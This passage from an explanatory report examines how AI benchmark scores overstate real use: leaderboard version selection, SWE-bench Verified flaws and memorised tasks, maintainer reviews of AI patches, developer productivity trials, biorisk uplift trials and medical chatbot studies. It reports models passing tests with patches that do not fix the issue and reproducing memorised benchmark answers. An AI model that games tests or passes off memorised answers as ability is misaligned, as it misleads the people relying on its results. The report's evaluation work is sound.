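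Picking the highest of several noisy scores produces an overestimate even if every score is honest. Suppose a developer has five versions, each with a true score of 1300. After a limited number of votes, they score 1287, 1291, 1298, 1306 and 1313. The average is 1299, close to the true score, but the developer picks the version with 1313 and announces that score, which is 13 points too high. If new voters judged the same version, it would most likely get about 1300.

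The expected error grows with the number of versions. If the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the higher of two scores will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of five about 12, and the highest of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with margins of roughly 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

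The researchers also simulated the effect, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary, and that they chose this amount arbitrarily. It adds that the real effect is minimal because a model on the leaderboard keeps collecting new votes, which soon cancel out any early luck.

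LMArena is right about luck, but versions can also differ in quality. Suppose the 27 versions have true scores that vary around 1300 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The winner will score about 1345 on average, and about 1336 when new voters judge it. Of its 45-point lead over the average version, about nine points are luck and 36 are a real improvement, which users get if the developer releases that version.

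Meta released a different version, so more votes for the experimental one could not have corrected the impression it gave of the released model. Luck can't plausibly explain most of the fall from second to 32nd. In Cohere's experiment, two copies of the same model scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them. An error of about that size wouldn't normally move a model 30 places. The customisation that LMArena described is a much more likely cause.

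Singh and colleagues tested how much a model can gain from being tailored to the leaderboard. They trained versions of a model on different shares of LMArena data and compared them on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the leaderboard. Increasing the share from 0 to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks. A company can collect such data through private testing, and it sees more of what users ask when it enters more versions. The researchers don't show that Meta used the data in this way.

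The score of 1417 may therefore have been roughly right for the experimental version, but it was too high for the Maverick that people could download. Meta's remark about customisation is partly fair, since a developer who downloads Maverick can train it further and might get a similar result. But that training would take skill and money, and would mostly make voters like the model's replies more. The experimental version's score is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than o3's performance on puzzles with a single right answer.

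### Rules on identifying the tested version

Within days of Maverick's release, LMArena promised new rules. Arena's policy, as updated on 30 April 2026, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version tested before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena also removes any model that the developer hasn't made public within two weeks of the score's release. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept the experimental version's second place while releasing a different Maverick.

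ARC Prize and Epoch AI have dealt with the problem mainly by labelling results. ARC Prize gives o3-preview and o3 separate names and requires results to include their cost. Epoch AI numbers the versions of FrontierMath and publishes its token limits and prompts, so readers can see when two scores come from different tests.

The written confirmation doesn't prevent selection, because a developer could test 27 versions privately, release the best one and truthfully confirm that it was the version tested. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every private score and suggested a limit of three versions per developer at a time. LMArena answered that a company can't simply report its highest test result, because LMArena publishes only the score of the model the company releases. Willison was disappointed that this reply didn't address the researchers' point. Arena's rules also apply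 only to its own leaderboard, so they don't cover results like OpenAI's 25.2% on FrontierMath, which OpenAI measured itself and presented at its own launch event.

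## Coding benchmarks compared with project maintainers and working developers

OpenAI's and Meta's announced scores were too high for their customers because the customers got different models. A score can also mislead people who get the tested model, if the test is easier than the job it stands for. Programming offers good evidence on this because AI developers usually announce a coding score with a new model, and many programmers then use the model at work.

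For about two years, the usual coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. In early 2026, OpenAI, which had released this version of the benchmark, stopped using it, and METR asked maintainers of some of those projects to judge AI answers that had passed. METR has also timed experienced programmers working with and without AI.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores an answer

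Open-source projects keep public lists of issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. A programmer who resolves one submits the change as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, then review the change and either merge it or ask for more work.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on software issues that people have already fixed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change. A program applies the change and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every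 test passes.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500. OpenAI wanted the benchmark partly for safety decisions. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of OpenAI's Medium risk level for models that act on their own.

A bad change can still pass the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmer edited. These may not cover everything a change can affect, so a model can fix the reported bug, break something else and still be marked correct. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions, which maintainers care about.

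### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI. Two of them work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had been passed by 265 of the changes, and METR used the other 31 to check whether good work was failing the tests.

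METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. It asked them to review each one as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automatic checks and were to overlook missing tests. This last instruction favoured the AI changes, because the models hadn't been asked to write proper tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged every one of them in the past. Review is partly a matter of taste, so even a perfect model would probably have had some changes turned down. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by the human rate:

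adjusted acceptance rate = share of tasks with an accepted change ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's change on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Those two gaps are enough to work out the approximate averages behind them:

| Average over the five models | Share of tasks | Gap from benchmark score |
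|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | 57.6% | |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Accepted, adjusted (22.7 ÷ 0.68) | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

After the adjustment, then, maintainers would have turned down about 42% of the changes that passed the tests. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

The 68% is uncertain because it rests on 47 fixes. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 55% and 81%, which would make the gap as small as 16 points or as large as 30. METR's published margins don't include this error. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the 43 may partly reflect that reviewer's strictness.

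The maintainers' strictness about details doesn't explain the gap. METR also asked them how close each change was to being mergeable, and counted 80% of the way as a pass. About 85% of the human fixes met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their benchmark scores.

### Reasons for rejection, and what better prompting might fix

Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons: poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's standards; breaking other code while solving the issue; and not properly solving the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes didn't properly solve the issue. Maintainers accepted about as many changes from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests,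 Claude Opus 4's only fault was often poor code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

These reasons have different implications for what the models could do at their best. If a change didn't fix the bug, a failure was counted as a success, so the score was too high even as a record of what the model had done. A clumsy but correct change shows that the model could solve the problem, and the model might have written neater code if asked.

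METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on the models' ability. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR thinks that better prompts and elicitation could fix many of the remaining problems. The comparison with human fixes is also uneven, because those fixes had already been through review, and a maintainer may have recognised some of them. The study used only one scaffold, and its newest model dates from 2025.

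Some evidence suggests that instructions alone won't close the gap. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) has 303 repair tasks whose specifications include requirements taken from real reviewers' comments. Four models produced 644 repairs that worked, but 221 of these (34%) didn't meet the reviewers' requirements. The models varied in ability, so the best may have met them more often.

METR's data don't establish whether the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates is growing. Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The evidence for the size of the gap is much stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon is about 50 minutes based on benchmark scores and about eight minutes based on acceptance rates, although both figures involve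 extrapolation because most of the tasks are short.

Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect measure of whether code is good. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 changes by AI agents that popular projects had merged with 5,044 changes by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. When an agent's change needed fixing, the same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes. This suggests that agents can often repair their mistakes once someone has noticed them, which a test with a single attempt doesn't measure.

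### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or problems with the test. It found one flaw that lowers scores and another that raises them.

The downward error comes from tests that reject correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't mention. One task, for example, asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names, so a working change fails if it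 gives the function another name. In another 26, the tests checked work that wasn't in the task description. In one, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together in the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests check all three, but the model is told about only one. The other seven had various other faults.

Training inflates scores because the issues and their fixes have been public for years, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added a parameter with that name.

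OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out anything they remembered. All three could reproduce fixes or exact details of the wording for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

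A rough calculation for GPT-5.2 shows that neither error is trivial. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memorization could have added about six points on those alone, and perhaps more on ordinary tasks. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the other 51 may have lowered the score by up to ten points. Nobody can tell from the total score which effect was larger.

Exposure in training also affects METR's comparison. If a model has memorized the original fix, its patch will tend to satisfy a maintainer as well as pass the tests, so the adjusted acceptance rate of 33% may be too high for issues that were not in the training data.

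### One valid fix rejected in 27 issues

METR found far less evidence than OpenAI that tests reject good work. OpenAI had found flaws in 82 of 138 tasks. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and accepted a failed change for only one of those issues.

Part of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose its tasks. It audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. The 82 flawed tasks it found are 16% of the whole benchmark, but it didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, though it now labels the benchmark as flawed.

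But METR also looked at failures, so this can't be the full explanation. A model that scored 58% would fail about 210 of the 500 tasks. If those included all 82 flawed tasks, they would make up 39% of its failures, and METR might have expected to find about ten such issues in the 27 failures it examined.

More importantly, OpenAI judged the tests, while METR's maintainers judged the code changes that models wrote. A test that requires a particular function name is unfair, but a change that fails it may also be wrong or too messy to merge. OpenAI counts such a task as flawed, but METR's maintainers would still reject the change. A model can therefore fail many flawed tasks without having written many acceptable fixes.

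METR's sample was also small and wasn't random, since the changes came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. The three projects may also have fairer tests than the rest, since OpenAI's published examples of flawed tests came from other projects. For its main result, METR assumed that the tests never reject a good change, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If the true rate were 19%, the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12, so the benchmark would still overstate what maintainers accept.

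### The replacement benchmark had similar faults

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer signs of memorisation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Software engineers judged 249 of them broken, while AI agents supervised by humans found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the withdrawal to July.

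By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of these had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers found to be the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A model might pass others by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic added footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-Bench Pro scores but kept publishing them.

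### Experienced developers with and without AI

Even a fair benchmark score measures what a model does alone, but most programmers work with the model and correct it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR tested whether this saves them time. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards.

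Each developer listed real issues that they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. When they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They worked until the change was ready, including any corrections after review, and reported their hours. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, in about two hours each. The result is a percentage change in time:

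change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

| Source | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers expected an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but it took 119. Their forecast was 43 percentage points too optimistic, and their estimate after doing the work was still off by 39. The forecasts didn't come from a pre-release test, but METR says the slowdown was surprising partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

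A model that solves half of the issues can still slow developers down. Suppose an issue takes an hour by hand, and prompting the model and checking its answer takes 35 minutes. If half of the answers are unusable and the developer then has to do those issues by hand, the average is 65 minutes per issue. The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking and doing nothing.

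### Objections to the slowdown

With only 16 developers, the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been close to zero. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts. Other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown.

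Another objection is that the developers weren't good at using the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours. Some developers also said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but the slowdown was similar for those who hadn't. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations like these and found support for five. They caution that the sample is too small to settle any of them.

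The trial's paper acknowledges that stronger elicitation might have changed the result. The developers used few tokens, and more computation, better prompts or a model trained on the project's code could have made the AI more reliable. The trial therefore measured how the AI performed as developers used it in early 2025, and provides little evidence about the best performance it could have reached.

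The setting matters even more, because these developers knew their code so well that AI could add little to what they knew, and it slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. A programmer starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might well save time. Earlier experiments found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks. One task was to write a very basic web server, and the models' training data probably included many examples of this.

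Becker and colleagues also had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on some of the projects' issues without human help. It often got the main function working but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. METR's maintainers later rejected many working changes for similar reasons.

### The 2026 update and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers even the central figures unreliable because of who took part and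 what they worked on.

Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

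Withholding such tasks makes AI look less useful. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and each takes two hours by hand. AI doesn't help with five of them but cuts the other five to 30 minutes each. The average time falls from 120 minutes to 75, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the average for the remaining seven falls only to about 94 minutes, a saving of 21%. If the developer withholds all five, the trial shows no saving. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

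Losing developers from the study also makes the time saved with AI look smaller if, as METR believes, those who refuse to take part tend to be the ones who gain most. Some participants also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the measured average time without AI is too short, which again makes the saving look smaller. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speed-up.

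A few of the problems could work in the other direction. Some developers had begun choosing tasks that suit AI, which would make it look more useful than it is for their work as a whole. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI, so the results weren't always comparable. Timing was unreliable too, because people worked on something else while an agent was running. METR judged these problems less severe. Its progress report (METR, 2026) says that recent models cause "material acceleration", while the update calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to newer tools.

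### Measuring the speed-up in other ways

Asking programmers how much AI speeds them up is cheaper than timing them, but less reliable. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick but not very important. METR's staff, who knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

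METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a study design in which participants can't withhold tasks, because everyone gets the same assignment and eight hours to work on it. In the pilot, the assignment was to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part, but the pilot therefore can't show how much either model speeds people up compared with using no AI.

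Company records cover far more people and don't depend on volunteers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output of finished software didn't rise by as much. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers' time had become the bottleneck, and SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure it because a program does all the checking.

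## Biology and medical test scores compared with trials in which people used the models

METR timed programmers working with and without AI. Researchers in biology and medicine have run similar trials with novices in a laboratory, members of the public and doctors. The models had scored well in these fields when tested alone, but in most of the trials they helped people less than the scores had suggested.

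The worry is that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Laboratory trials of this risk take months, so developers have to decide on safeguards before they have the results.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had, including filters that block a narrow range of answers about biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy requires these protections, called AI Safety Level 3, if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also requires them if the company can't show that the model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)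 says the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but applied them because it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests put the model below the threshold.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the internet group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, so the uplift from Opus 4 was about 2.5 times. These are the main results for Opus 4:

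| Test | Opus 4's result | Anthropic's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.53 times the internet group's score | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules out the threshold, above 0.8 suggests the model has reached it |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts or better on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
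| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the expert average | Expert average of 22.1% |

The uplift of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86, which is above the limit. However, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, which is evidence of lower risk.

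The upper limit is harder to make sense of. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, point out that five times 25% is 125%, so if 100% was the highest possible score, no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant extra risk. They still thought the decision was largely justified. They thought the tests were not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a weapon, but made it plausible enough that Anthropic couldn't rule it out.

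OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) treats ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI took this precaution, as it did with GPT-5 a month later, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past the threshold.

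ChatGPT agent improved only slightly on earlier models in most of OpenAI's tests. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, it did no better than earlier models, although even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the human average of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other model but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it would help people with laboratory experience most. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

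Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk, and said the rating meant that the model can give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had given the rating as a precaution, without having found that the model could provide such help.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. The questions are meant to require practical knowledge that nobody can look up online, and many include images. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies all the true ones and no false ones.

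According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. That sounds low partly because experts get credit only if they judge every statement in a question correctly. An expert who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists, according to a METR (2026) article by one of the researchers who later ran the laboratory trial.

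A score above the experts' average is weak evidence that a model needs safeguards. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts, and Anthropic had released it without the stricter protections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a newer model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology test is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous because making a weapon also takes manual skill and a laboratory.

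### Novices in a laboratory, with and without AI

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These included o3 and Claude Opus 4, the model behind Anthropic's decision. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI developers, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

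The participants came to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks from late June to late August 2025. They had five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling two loops of DNA from a choice of fragments
- producing a virus (the trial used a harmless one that makes cells glow green)
- measuring an amount of RNA

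The second, third and fourth tasks are the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
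| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row, the main outcome the researchers had registered in advance, shows no benefit from AI. The cell task shows a possible benefit. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour as large as the second row's would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and one as large as the third row's about 2.5% of the time. Those figures count only gaps in AI's favour, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than the 2.5% suggests. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner on average.

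Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks, using a measure called the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), so AI probably raised success rates by about 40%, but it may have lowered them or more than doubled them. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the registered analysis. They also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step, which suggests that the models helped people get started and keep going even when they didn't finish.

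The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like. By the last week, the AI group thought the models were less useful than it had in the second week, while the group without AI had become more convinced that AI would have helped.

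### Does the result show that the risk was overestimated?

The AI group did much worse in the trial than many people had predicted. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, while a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The panel's forecast for the AI group was 22 points too high. About five of those points came from underestimating how hard the tasks were, since the forecast for the internet group was also too high. The panel had expected AI to raise the completion rate by 15 points, but it appeared to lower it by 1.4 points.

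The expected benefit may still have been closer to the truth than this result suggests. With only nine successes in total, the main result is compatible with a risk ratio from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes the 2.25 implied by the panel's forecast. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only about 36% of the time. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. The trial is decent evidence that these models didn't multiply beginners' success several times over, but weak evidence against a doubling.

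The trial also tested a moderate effort to get help from the models. Participants had four hours of general training in using AI, could work on the tasks only during sessions, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable, because a determined person might practise for longer or use software built for laboratory work. The trial therefore measured how well lightly trained beginners performed, and the best possible performance with the models could be much higher.

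In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and let people do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without AI, which was better than expected for a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. This weakens the argument that the need for practical know-how will keep beginners out whatever AI can do.

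The 2025 safeguard decisions were precautions, so these results don't make them wrong. Anthropic had written that trials based on written plans are much weaker evidence than real-world tests, and that it was unsure how much hands-on skill mattered. Its figure of 2.53 compares scores on a written plan, whereas Hong and colleagues compare the shares of people who succeeded at an experiment, so subtracting one from the other would not show how far off the earlier result was, or in which direction. Many readers inferred for themselves that a model with more virology knowledge than most virologists would make a beginner perform like a virologist, and that is the estimate that now looks too high.

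The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's answers. The same forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high, so they evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of the obstacles.

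### Biology on a screen, and larger trials

Beginners get much more from AI when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions from several biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with or without AI. AI raised their adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about 3.4 times as high as without it. On a programming task about designing DNA fragments, AI raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778. Long written answers about virology were the only task on which AI brought no benefit.

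This study suggests that much of the benefit disappears between getting a good answer and making an experiment work. Beginners could get correct answers out of the models, often about as many as the models gave on their own. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different people and tasks, and the laboratory participants also had trouble getting correct DNA sequences. But it helps explain how the same kind of model can triple a beginner's test score and help far less with laboratory work.

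Hong and colleagues published their result nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, when both Anthropic and OpenAI already had newer models. To get such evidence in time to use it, a developer has to run the trial before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes such a trial, which compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-specialists, divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A sample this large would reduce the effect of chance, although splitting each of the four fields into three experimental groups leaves about 44 teams per group.

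### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In medicine, the gap between how well a model scores alone and how well people do with its help can be even larger. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the cause might be and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any sources they liked, mostly search engines.

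When the researchers gave the same cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The models' own score would have been about 60 percentage points too high as a forecast of how well the public would do with the models' help. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do, which the models alone got right 56.3% of the time and people using them got right less than 44.2% of the time.

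In the conversations, people often left out important details when they described their symptoms, and the models sometimes misunderstood them. When a model did mention the right condition, people didn't always include it in their answer. A test that gives the model a complete description of the case can't reveal any of these problems.

### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual sources, and the other half had only their usual sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next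 steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group an answer came from.

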